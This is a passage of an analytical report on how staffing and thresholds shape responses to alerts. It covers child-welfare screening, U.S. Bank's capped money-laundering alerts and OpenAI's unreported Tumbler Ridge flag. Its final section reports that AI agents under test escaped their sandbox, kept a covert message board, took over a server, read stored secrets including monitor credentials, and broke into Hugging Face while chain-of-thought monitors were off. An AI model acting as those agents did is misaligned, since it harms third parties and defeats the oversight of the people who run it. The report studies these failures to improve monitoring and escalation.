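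They were worse at noticing scores that were too high. When the software displayed the mandatory label by mistake, staff still investigated 57% of the reports, compared with 66% of all reports with the label. Below the highest scores, overestimates made little visible difference. Perhaps screeners worried more about leaving a child in danger than about sending a social worker to a harmless family, or perhaps alarming facts are easier to notice than their absence.

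A recalculated score is still only the model's estimate, so agreement with it doesn't prove that the screeners were right. The investigations are a better check. Among the reports scored 11 to 15 that staff investigated, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose displayed score was too low, and for 15% of the others. This is good evidence that the screeners had noticed real problems, although nobody knows what investigators would have found in the families they never visited.

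These screeners did much better than the students in Skitka's flight simulator, who mostly followed the computer when it was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest this was partly because the screeners heard the calls themselves, could look up the county records that the software had misread, and had learned the job before the tool existed. The researchers wondered whether people hired afterwards would do as well, but couldn't tell from their data.

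The study also shows how staffing limits what a flag can do. The county screened in about 45% of reports both before and after it introduced the tool, probably because it was already investigating as many as it could. But it investigated 71% of the reports that met the criteria for the mandatory label under the recalculated score, up from 58%, and a smaller share of lower-scoring reports. Social workers then opened a case after 21% of investigations, up from 18%, and linked another 23% to a case that was already open, up from 19%.

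Later disputes have mostly been about race and about who chose the threshold. In 2022, Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues calculated that the gap between the screen-in rates for Black and white children would have been 20 percentage points if the county had followed the tool alone, compared with 9 when screeners made the decisions. The county replied that this scenario was far removed from how it used the tool, which had never made decisions alone. That is a fair point about the county's policy, but it also means that the policy's fairness depended partly on screeners overriding the tool. In interviews that Anna Kawakami and colleagues published the same year, some screeners described pressure from the organisation not to disagree with the tool too often.

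In 2023, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group argued that the tool's designers had made policy decisions that looked like technical ones, such as giving the whole household the score of its highest-scoring child. The Associated Press reported the same year that US Justice Department lawyers were examining complaints that the tool discriminated against parents with disabilities. The county has revised the model, so the override rates from 2016 and 2017 may no longer apply.

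### U.S. Bank: alerts capped to fit the staff

US law requires banks to report suspicious transactions to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes office, and large banks rely on software to find them. In February 2018, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged U.S. Bancorp, the owner of the country's fifth-largest bank, U.S. Bank, with failing to run an adequate system (*Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*). Prosecutors agreed to defer the charges, and in return the company accepted a $528 million penalty and a detailed statement of facts, so it has admitted most of what follows.

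When U.S. Bank installed monitoring software in 2004, the vendor recommended that one of its tools produce a fixed number of alerts each month instead of flagging everything above a set level of risk. According to the statement from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, the bank started at 1,500 alerts a month and had cut this to 500 by 2009, while the bank was growing. It also ran 22 rules that searched for particular patterns, and capped the six that produced the most alerts. As early as 2005, the bank acknowledged in an internal document that staffing levels increasingly determined the limits.

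Bank employees chose which alerts from several wire-transfer rules to investigate, a process they called triage. The bank had no written procedure for this until a regulator asked about it in April 2014. In June 2013, the wire-transfer rules had flagged more than 57,000 customers, possibly with some duplicates, and the bank investigated fewer than 100, or less than 0.2%.

Under another rule, an account that had set off an alert could not set off another for 90 days, no matter how suspicious its activity became, according to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018). A limited review of three search rules in 2013 found that this had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating.

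The bank knew it was missing transactions it should have reported, because its own staff had measured the problem. From at least 2007, they sampled transactions that fell just below the caps and investigated them as if they had been alerts. In an October 2009 count, 17 of 47 such items led to a suspicious-activity report (36%, although the internal memo gives 26%). In November 2011, the employee who ran the tests reported rates between 30% and 80% for the four rules tested, and FinCEN puts the average at 50%.

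Staff asked to lower the thresholds, but the bank had only about 30 investigators, and in April 2012 it stopped the tests instead. According to the minutes, it did so because most of the customers concerned would eventually rise above the threshold anyway. The employee who wrote the minutes had learned from a colleague that this claim was based on a small sample, in which fewer than half of the customers did.

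U.S. Bank's employees wrote memos about the problem, so the term "practical drift" doesn't fit, at least after the first few years. In Snook's case, the helicopter crews and fighter pilots didn't know how far their habits had moved apart. In December 2009, the head of the bank's money-laundering team told the chief compliance officer that his staff were "stretched dangerously thin" and asked for a meeting. He got no answer and wrote again in April 2010. Several months later, the bank hired two more investigators.

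A new head of the team arrived in 2012 and ordered an end to the monthly limit. His staff replaced it with a fixed risk score, chosen because it would produce about 500 alerts a month, so the number of alerts hardly changed. In 2013 he and a colleague prepared a presentation for the chief executive that mentioned the caps, but the chief compliance officer removed the references to them.

The bank later reviewed transactions from the six months before it fixed each problem, which produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 reports, covering $719 million. About 9% of these alerts led to a report, a much smaller share than in the earlier tests. That is to be expected, since the tests looked only just below the caps of a few productive rules and the later review covered much more. Still, 9% is ten times the precision of the detector in the invented chatbot example.

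Even an alert that somebody investigated could be closed without an explanation, as happened with Scott Tucker, a U.S. Bank customer. His illegal lending business moved most of its more than $2 billion in revenue through accounts at the bank, many of them nominally owned by Native American tribes. In April 2011, the software flagged cash withdrawals from an account linked to his brother. An analyst sent questions to the local branch, where an employee replied that he was "hesitant to contact this customer due to the valuable relationship". With a 30-day deadline approaching, the analyst closed the alert before anyone had explained the withdrawals. After news reports about Tucker that autumn, the bank investigated again and closed the tribal accounts, but it filed no report and let him keep others. It reported him only when prosecutors sent a subpoena in November 2013. A court convicted him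 in 2017.

### How capacity becomes the threshold

In each of these fields, the written rules are based on risk, but staff time strongly affects which cases get attention. U.S. Bank set the number of alerts directly. Allegheny County continued to investigate 45% of reports. Hospital wards have no official limit on emergency calls, but staff in eight of the studies that O'Neill and colleagues reviewed named staff shortages as an obstacle. A ward's actual threshold for calling may therefore be higher on a busy night than on a quiet afternoon, without anyone having decided this.

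Limiting the number of cases can be reasonable. Thirty investigators can't read 57,000 files, and reading the 500 most suspicious is better than reading 500 at random. But U.S. Bank based its limit on staffing year after year, hid this from its regulator and stopped the tests that showed what it was missing. Such tests help a bank decide whether to hire more investigators. If half of the cases just below the limit are real, one more investigator will find many of them, but if only one in a thousand is real, the money may do more good elsewhere. Once U.S. Bank had to pay for enough staff, it increased its alert investigators from about 30 to 228.

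The records staff leave differ more than the shortages do. A doctor who overrides a medication alert leaves a log entry, even if the reason in it is useless. In Allegheny, a supervisor approved each override of a mandatory label, so two people had considered it. U.S. Bank also had a record, but it was false. A nurse who decides not to call the emergency team usually leaves no record, because under the protocol staff record only the calls they make.

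People also learn about their mistakes at very different speeds. A nurse who waits too long may see the patient collapse within hours. A call screener may hear what the social worker found, but only if someone visited the family. A bank analyst who closes an alert will probably never learn whether the customer was a criminal. Reviewers at a chatbot company get feedback closer to the analyst's, although some of their cases are as urgent as the nurse's.

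They would also find it hard to copy the bank's tests. In the invented chatbot example, reviewers close about 980 flags, and fewer than 2 of them involve a dangerous user. A sample of 47 closed flags, the size of the bank's 2009 count, would have about a 92% chance of containing none of these. The company would have to recheck more than a third of the closed flags for a 50% chance of including one. The second reviewer would then have to recognise the danger that the first had missed.

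## The Tumbler Ridge case: a flagged ChatGPT user and no call to police

The invented chatbot company in the earlier examples fails to report most of the dangerous users its reviewers escalate. In June 2025, OpenAI made a similar decision about a real user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. After its systems flagged her account, the company banned it but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, she killed eight people.

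OpenAI has confirmed some facts about the decision, and the Wall Street Journal has reported others from unnamed sources. People suing the company have made further allegations, which have not been tested at trial.

### The flag and the decision

OpenAI confirms that it banned the account for misusing its models "in furtherance of violent activities" (BetaKit, *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*). One of the lawsuits alleges that the automated flag was for "gun violence activity and planning" (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

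The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* relays an account from the Journal's sources of what happened between the flag and the ban. Van Rootselaar had written about gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees discussed her posts. Some saw signs of a possible real attack and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but the managers decided against it.

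OpenAI has confirmed that outcome. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the case had not met the company's threshold for a referral, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

The plaintiffs claim more than the Journal reported. They allege that two employees who reviewed the account found a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026).

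These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's threshold required a threat to be both credible and imminent, and a reviewer could easily think a threat credible but not imminent. The investigators may have found a credible threat, as the plaintiffs allege, while the managers correctly concluded that the case did not meet the threshold. The argument inside the company would then have been about whether the rule was a good one.

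In June 2025 the attack was about eight months away, so it was not imminent. Even a reviewer who had foreseen it exactly could have read the word "imminent" literally and not called the police.

It is also unclear how specific her posts were. Global News' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* describes a September 2026 article in the US magazine Mother Jones claiming that OpenAI banned the account over talk of attacking a real, famous shopping mall. The magazine did not describe its sources, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Global News. A named target would make a threat more credible, but a famous place can be the setting for a fantasy, and she never attacked a mall.

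The Decoder notes that she had also allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a mall on Roblox, a gaming platform. OpenAI's reviewers had no obvious way to see that. This is a reason to refer doubtful cases to the police, who can combine a company's warning with information from elsewhere.

### The second account

After the ban, Van Rootselaar kept using ChatGPT through a second account, which OpenAI says it found only after the shooting. The company therefore did not know that a user it had judged dangerous enough to ban was still using its service.

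Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), which draws on material from her chat history and several other sources, reports that she repeatedly discussed building and using firearms with the chatbot between June 2025 and February 2026. Some of those conversations might have persuaded managers who had doubts in June, but OpenAI has said nothing to suggest that a reviewer saw them. The company says it was unaware of the second account. The detector may have missed the account, or it may have flagged it without anyone connecting the flag to her. The magazine's September article also claimed that ChatGPT had advised her on how to avoid being flagged again, which, if true, would make it more likely that the detector missed the account.

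Infobae reports, citing OpenAI's court filings, that use of "the account" averaged about 30 messages a day from January to October 2025 and about three a day from November. These figures can't cover only the banned account, because OpenAI closed it in June. Perhaps they combine both accounts. If not, the second account was already open when OpenAI banned the first, although BetaKit and Bond both say she created it afterwards.

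How to prevent a repeat depends on whether the user opened her second account before or after the ban. A company could find an existing account by searching its accounts on the day of the ban, but to stop a banned user from returning later, it must recognise her when she signs up again. OpenAI says its enforcement may include both steps.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed five students and an educational assistant and injured about two dozen other people before killing herself.

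### How the decision became public

After learning of the attack, OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The public heard about the flagged account 11 days after the shooting, when the Journal published its report. The following Tuesday, Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, summoned senior OpenAI staff to Ottawa to explain how the company escalates cases. He said ministers left disappointed by the lack of "concrete changes".

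Two days later, OpenAI disclosed the second account in a letter to Solomon. It also wrote that under its current rules it would have referred the first account to the police.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised to the community for not alerting the police when the company first flagged the account. "I believe an apology is necessary," he wrote in a letter quoted by Mint. OpenAI has not conceded that anyone broke its rules in June 2025. It says the case fell below its threshold at the time but would meet its current one.

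### The dispute over who decided

In September 2026, 30 people who had been at the school during the shooting, including students, teachers and a principal, filed new complaints against OpenAI and Altman. They alleged that the company's Intelligence and Investigations team had recommended telling the RCMP and that its global affairs team had overruled the recommendation. The global affairs team, led by veteran political strategist Chris Lehane, handles public relations, public policy and political relationships.

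In one complaint, a seventh-grade teacher alleges that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and that Altman ratified it. The teacher alleges this "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but doesn't know first-hand, so it is weaker evidence than a statement from someone who attended the discussions.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had any part in the original decision or that the investigators reported to him. He also denied that political or public relations concerns played a role. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department both report to him.

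Kwon's account fits his colleague Brian Fishman's testimony to the Southport Inquiry that experts in the legal team make the final decision on referrals. But Fishman was describing the general process. In the statements Bond quotes, Kwon does not name the person who decided this case or say whether the investigators recommended a referral.

Both sides have a strong interest in their version, because a decision made to protect the company's image would look much worse to a jury than a cautious reading of a privacy rule. OpenAI's internal review records could probably settle which version is right, since they may show who took part in the decision and what reasons they gave.

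In both versions, a lawyer or a political strategist made the final decision, rather than the investigators who knew the case best. Tim Marple, who worked on the investigations team in 2024, has a broader objection. He told NPR that the only people examining the safety systems are "the same people who make money from it". That would be equally true if the investigators had made the decision.

### How formal the rule was

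OpenAI clearly had some kind of threshold. Its spokeswoman quoted one to the Journal, and the policy the company published in August 2025, which Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* summarised, also required an imminent threat. But that policy came out about two months after OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar, so it doesn't prove that staff had the same rule in June.

The wording has also varied. The spokeswoman referred to a credible and imminent "risk", while Fishman referred in testimony to credible and imminent "planning". The second is stricter if taken literally, since a person can be dangerous without having planned anything. The difference may only be loose phrasing, but a reviewer with a borderline case would need to know which version applied.

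The best evidence of how staff worked is the Journal's report of a summer 2025 meeting, where they developed the referral criteria from about ten cases. Mint gives no exact date for the meeting, so it is unclear whether it came before or after the decision on Van Rootselaar, or whether her case was one of the ten.

There are at least two ways to interpret this meeting. OpenAI may have had a written threshold and used real cases to agree on what it meant, which is a sensible way to train people to apply a vague standard. Or it may have had little more than a phrase, and staff were deciding the actual rule as they discussed cases. That would resemble the unwritten rules described earlier, although lawyers attended and someone may well have written down the result.

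The public still does not know several things about June 2025:

- what the referral rule said, and whether anyone had written it down
- who had the authority to decide, and whether that person read the conversations or only a summary
- whether the decision-maker had to record a reason
- whether investigators who disagreed could appeal to anyone else
- whether anyone planned to look at the case again later

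The case doesn't prove that OpenAI had no written procedure. A company can have a detailed procedure and still make a bad decision, particularly if the procedure contains a vague word like "imminent". A dozen employees discussed the case, which shows that they took it seriously but not whether they were following set steps.

OpenAI's small number of referrals may have made an informal approach seem workable. The reported total was 15 to 30 a year, or one every 12 to 24 days. At that pace, a group of senior people can discuss each case at length and remember the earlier ones. They may see little need for a form or a deadline until the number of cases grows.

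### Other users whom staff discussed

The Journal's sources described two other cases, both involving teenagers and schools. The table compares what staff reportedly saw in each.

| User | What staff reportedly saw | Referred to police | Violence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee student | Apparent planning of a school shooting | Yes | Not stated |
| Texas teenager | Role-play of shootings at his school, photos of himself with a gun, a map of the school | No | None that employees know of |
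| Van Rootselaar, June 2025 | Several days of gun violence scenarios | No | Killed eight people |

From these descriptions, the Texas case looks more alarming than Van Rootselaar's did in June. The teenager's photos showed a gun, and he had a map of a particular school. He called the sessions fantasies, and the managers may have given that some weight, but someone choosing one of the two unreported cases to refer to the police would probably have chosen his. There are no reports that he has hurt anyone.

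The comparison is rough, because the published descriptions are only a few sentences long and come from people who were frustrated with the company. The cases might rank differently if the full conversations were available. Even so, the comparison shows how hard it is to set a threshold for calling the police, because one low enough to include Van Rootselaar would probably include the Texas teenager too.

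The Tennessee referral also shows that OpenAI was willing to call the police about a student. Its managers were trying to distinguish apparent planning from violent role-play. The distinction is reasonable in principle, but a user can move from one to the other without saying so, and some people may rehearse a real plan as a story.

Another case may involve an earlier step, the automated flagging itself. Florida's attorney general is criminally investigating OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The accused gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice. Bond does not report whether OpenAI's systems flagged him. If they did not, a looser rule for referring flagged users to police would have made no difference.

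### OpenAI's case for restraint

The Journal reported that OpenAI held back out of concern for users' privacy and the distress that unannounced police visits can cause. The company's legal team made the privacy argument, reportedly echoing Altman's views.

These harms are real, and the Brazilian farmer's 54 days in custody may be an example if he is innocent. Someone who confides violent thoughts to a chatbot may be trying to control them, and a visit from armed officers could make things worse.

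The privacy argument is weaker than it first appears, because reviewers had already read the conversations before anyone debated a referral. All that remained was whether to share them with the police, which is a much bigger step than an internal review but affects only the few users whom reviewers escalate.

The argument about police visits also depends on what else the company can do. OpenAI had no parental controls in June 2025 and introduced them that autumn. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, from July 2026, OpenAI notifies parents who have linked their account to their teenager's if it deactivates the teenager's account over violence. A parent can lock up a gun or call a doctor without involving the police. But the notice reaches only families who have linked their accounts, and parents may be the wrong people to tell, since Van Rootselaar's first victims were members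 of her own family.

OpenAI has not published an estimate of how much harm an unnecessary police visit does compared with a missed attack. Without one, its reasons support having some threshold but do little to show where it should be. A manager could accept every point the legal team made and still favour referring ten times as many users to police.

### What OpenAI changed

In the February letter, OpenAI told Solomon that it had spent several months refining its referral criteria with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. This work produced the more flexible criteria described earlier, which do not require a user to mention a target, means or time.

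The change on timing matters to the June decision because, under a strict reading of "imminent", a user who gives no date poses no imminent risk. If reviewers can now infer the risk from other signs, they could refer someone like Van Rootselaar without knowing when she meant to act. This makes OpenAI's statement that it would refer the account today at least plausible. However, the company made that statement knowing about the shooting and under heavy political pressure, and nobody outside the company has tested the new criteria on a mix of old cases.

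If OpenAI was already loosening its criteria before February, it could also have reviewed the cases it had closed under the old ones. BetaKit's account of the letter mentions no such review. Managers who change a threshold usually think about future flags, but here OpenAI already had a record of the most dangerous user.

OpenAI also promised direct points of contact with the Canadian police and a better system for detecting banned users who return. A direct contact could make it easier for staff to refer a case, because they could explain their doubts to an officer who knows how to interpret a chatbot transcript. Solomon welcomed the commitments but said he had not seen a detailed plan for carrying them out.

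OpenAI announced its figure of more than 200 referrals for the third quarter in a post on 30 October 2026. Besides the missing baseline, Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) found no breakdown by place and no way to check the number independently. The post links to two news stories as examples of referrals that made a difference. These are encouraging, but readers can't infer from them how the other 198 or so referrals turned out.

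At more than two referrals a day, it is no longer practical for a dozen people to discuss every case at length. OpenAI must now rely on written criteria, the habits of a larger team, or both. The quality of the procedure probably matters more than it did in 2025, even if the threshold is better.

Some of the new measures need no human decision. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. These steps are quick and easy to reverse. They could also push a user to another service, as the ban pushed Van Rootselaar to another account, unless a reviewer examines the case after repeated pauses. The published descriptions don't specify whether this will happen.

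OpenAI's first Community Safety Report should help a little. It will cover the second half of 2026, with updates every six months, and will include anonymised examples. But unless OpenAI adds figures from 2025, the report can't show how many similar users the company declined to refer under its old rule.

### The lawsuits and the fight over records

Families of seven people killed or injured sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026. They accused the company of failing to notify the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting. Thirty more complaints followed in September. David Eby, then premier of British Columbia, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

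OpenAI filed dozens of motions that month to dismiss the cases (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). British Columbia then sued over the failure to notify the authorities, as Moon (2026) reported on 22 September in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. The local school district has also sued.

By November, OpenAI was asking a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, to dismiss 41 suits. According to Infobae, which relays reporting by the Canadian news site The Logic, OpenAI's main arguments are that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with a chatbot and that the company had no duty to warn the police. A victim's husband had invoked the duty that California places on psychotherapists, and OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed therapist. Field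 (2026) covers the same filing in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*.

OpenAI also told the court that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. This may help its legal defence by suggesting that nobody could have predicted where the attack would happen. It is a weaker reason for not calling the police, because OpenAI's current criteria allow for users who never name a target.

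OpenAI wants a court in British Columbia to hear the case. The province wants it to stay in the United States, where it says the most important evidence is held, including the chat logs and the company's internal review records (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*). Corley scheduled a hearing for 17 December on this dispute and on a request from the Journal's publisher to open the court records.

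After her party lost an election, the departing attorney general, Niki Sharma, called on the incoming premier, Lorne Doerkson, to confirm that he would continue the province's suit, CityNews reported in *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026). In early December, the province was still among the plaintiffs.

OpenAI tried to keep the complete chat logs sealed, arguing in part that releasing them could affect the RCMP's investigation. Corley ruled against the company on 3 December. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she found no specific, compelling reason for secrecy and noted that the RCMP had not asked for it. She allowed narrow redactions, for example of advice on making weapons. The province and the school district had said the full record was more than 4,000 pages long.

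The ruling concerns public access to the logs and doesn't decide whether OpenAI was at fault. The logs should show how explicit Van Rootselaar was, but they can't show how employees interpreted her messages or who overruled whom. That information would be in separate internal review records.

British Columbia's privacy commissioner also asked OpenAI in February for information about its policies and practices, and about Van Rootselaar's interactions with its applications. The commissioner's office says the company did not comply, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered OpenAI to produce the information. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order.

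The commissioner is mainly investigating how ChatGPT used personal information and whether its answers could influence a user's behaviour, so the documents may reveal only part of the referral process. OpenAI's resistance to the commissioner doesn't mean it has refused to help the police. An RCMP spokesman told Global News that every company that received a request in the investigation had complied.

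### How much one case can show

The Tumbler Ridge case is good evidence that a dangerous user can be detected and reviewed by humans without being reported to the police. The weak points were leadership's decision not to call the police and the failure to notice the user's second account.

We can't tell from this case how often such decisions go wrong, because OpenAI has not published how many users raised similar concerns among its reviewers and harmed nobody. Suppose its managers had declined to refer 20 such users and one of them later attacked people. Each would have posed a 5% risk, far above the 1% threshold in the earlier example. If they had declined to refer 200, the risk would have been 0.5%, and referring them all would make sense only if a missed attack were at least 199 times as bad as a false referral. Many people would accept that ratio for a school shooting, but it means police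 would visit 199 harmless users.

Hindsight makes the warning look clearer than it was. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of past events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those who knew the ending rated it as more likely than the others did and gave more weight to the details that pointed towards it.

The problem is worse here because the public is learning about conversations that the June reviewers never saw. Mother Jones describes a photo of a homemade gun magazine that Van Rootselaar uploaded in September 2025, three months after the ban. Readers who know that detail will find it hard to imagine the case without it. In a fair test of the June decision, reviewers would see only the material that the dozen employees had, mixed in with other flagged accounts from the same weeks. They would not recognise any of the accounts,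 and they would choose which ones to refer.

If the Journal's sources are right, some employees wanted to call the police before anyone had been hurt, so the case for calling doesn't rest only on hindsight. Their concern deserves weight, but how much depends on how often they recommended referrals. A recommendation is a much stronger warning if investigators make one for every hundred thousand users than if they make one every day. OpenAI could clarify this by publishing how many referrals its investigators recommended in 2025, how many its managers turned down, and what is known about those users now.

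## Warnings before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI employees had noticed signs of trouble three times in the previous seven weeks.

Most of what the public knows about these warnings comes from OpenAI's technical report and its blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, both published on 26 August 2026.

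### What a team saw in late May

In May 2026, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on a shared server that supplied them with software. In the first note, on 12 May, an agent asked whether any other agent had a missing file. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately and had given many of them no internet access.

By 26 May, some of the agents had found a way to get online. OpenAI says that around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the notes as a message board, as well as forbidden internet access.

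OpenAI has not named the team or described what the team did next. The team may have told nobody, or it may have told a manager who did nothing. It may also have thought it was looking at an ordinary fault in a training run. Agents often find shortcuts that their trainers didn't intend, and OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of those it has observed.

The May sighting probably looked like the least serious warning at the time, but it may have been the most valuable. The model mainly responsible for the breach went through part of its training while the message board and the internet access existed. OpenAI later found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of the training runs behind that model, and that training had reinforced the behaviour. If someone had escalated the sighting in May, OpenAI could have corrected the training before the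 behaviour grew stronger. An alert in July could still stop a test, but the agents had already learned the behaviour.

### The alert of 27 June

On 27 June, a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of how well agents can find and exploit security flaws. They also found that the agents were using the software server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call response staff then advised that the test did not need to stop.

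The detector raised a flag, and the people who opened it largely understood it. As far as outsiders can tell, the case went no further. The word "advised" suggests that someone else may have had the final say, but OpenAI doesn't identify that person or say whether the on-call staff could have stopped the test themselves. It has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a test.

The responders had a reasonable excuse for staying calm about the scanning. Agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so scanning there is much weaker evidence of danger (it has a lower likelihood ratio, in the terms used earlier) than it would be from an agent filling in a spreadsheet. Staying calm about the message board is harder to excuse, because OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart.

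They also did not know that the agents had gained administrator access to the server the day before. According to OpenAI's account, responders found evidence of this only on 5 July. Anyone who knew this would presumably have been more worried about letting the agents continue.

Earlier escapes may have made this one seem ordinary. The Decoder quotes an anonymous OpenAI employee who told TIME that "models have broken out of sandboxes before" (isolated environments for running software) and that staff always try to patch the gaps. If the on-call staff had come to regard escapes as routine, their advice would be an example of what Vaughan calls the normalization of deviance. But OpenAI hasn't published their reasons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the technical report contains essentially none of the OpenAI employees'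 reasoning. This omission is serious because the same advice could have come from careful assessment or from fatigue.

### The repair and restart in early July

Late on 4 July, heavy activity by the agents knocked the software server offline. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert the next day, and this time responders found that the agents had taken control of the server. They shut it down, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and brought a rebuilt server online. On 6 July, they told the software's maker about the flaw. This was a quick and fairly thorough response to a compromised server.

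The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know that the message board existed, or why it mattered that the agents were communicating. On-call responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May. OpenAI hasn't explained why this information didn't reach the leaders. The rebuild happened to wipe the board, removing the most visible sign of the agents' cooperation from the working server before the leaders learned of it.

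The leaders therefore saw a software flaw and fixed it. If they had also had the May and June observations, they might have seen that the agents kept looking for ways out and passing on what they found, which closing one gap does little to stop. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July and started a new message board that afternoon.

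Some outside security specialists think OpenAI should have known better at this point, even without the earlier warnings. Jake Williams, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), argued that the security team clearly knew its agents were exploiting the server but failed to add monitoring that would catch them doing it again. He called this "nothing short of negligence". His argument depends less on hindsight than most criticism of OpenAI does, because nobody needed to foresee an attack on Hugging Face to think that the server the agents had just taken over was worth watching.

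### The alert that came after the breach

The breach ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI describes no alert that reached its staff between the restart and 19 July. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

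At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity linked to the software server. Responders began stopping the test at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. That would be a respectable time for a bank to investigate an alert, but OpenAI's agents could do a lot of damage in a few hours. During the delay, they read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors.

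On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation, and the companies realised that they were probably looking at the same incident. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff didn't realise their models had broken out for a second time until Hugging Face disclosed the hack. This implies they already knew about an earlier escape, which fits the events of May to July. The first public statement, by OpenAI (2026), said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is true of the 19 July alert, but staff had seen similar behaviour weeks before, and the statement mentioned none of these earlier signals.

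### Would better monitors have prevented it?

OpenAI says it missed the breach mainly because its chain-of-thought monitors "did not run" on the tests that led to it. These monitors read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, and OpenAI was using them on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents. The company says the version in use by late August would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face if it had been running in July.

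OpenAI later tested its new system by replaying the recorded activity. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

This result is encouraging but less impressive than it sounds, because OpenAI says it used hindsight to improve its monitors' ability to catch this kind of behaviour, so the replay tested them on an incident it had already studied closely. The timing is also odd. According to the technical report, agents reached the internet on 8 July, about 76 hours before they first extracted information from a Hugging Face server, so an alert 30 hours before the breach would have come almost two days after they got online. OpenAI may be counting from a more serious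 escape on the night of 9 July, in which case the published result doesn't show whether the monitors would have caught the access on 8 July.

A real incident in September is better evidence, since OpenAI couldn't have tuned its monitors on it beforehand. A model in training reached the live internet, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

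Even a perfect alert would have needed a sensible response. On 27 June, OpenAI received an alert, correctly identified the source and let the test continue. An alert based on the agents' chain of thought would probably have been harder to dismiss, because the agents often stated explicitly what they were doing. One wrote that they were attacking a third party and that this was "arguably unauthorized". A responder who read that would have known that the agents had gone beyond the test, whereas scanning could easily have been part of it.

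The monitors were off, and OpenAI wrote in July that it had intentionally left its deployment safeguards disabled because the test was meant to measure the models' hacking abilities. That is a good reason to disable safeguards that refuse or block dangerous requests, since they would lower the score, but a much weaker reason to disable a monitor that only reads the record and alerts staff.

Staffing may have been part of the reason. According to The Decoder, four people familiar with OpenAI's training told Reuters that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that wasn't monitored by default. They also said the company often ran several evaluations at once, producing so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. More monitoring would have helped only if employees had time to read the alerts.

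### Which explanation fits which weeks

The missing monitors can explain why OpenAI didn't notice the breach, but not why it failed to act on what its staff had already noticed.

| Period in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff knew | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team had seen the message board and forbidden internet access | Failure to escalate |
| 27 June to 4 July | Responders had traced the scanning and the message board to the test, but not the agents' control of the server | Failure to escalate, with incomplete detection |
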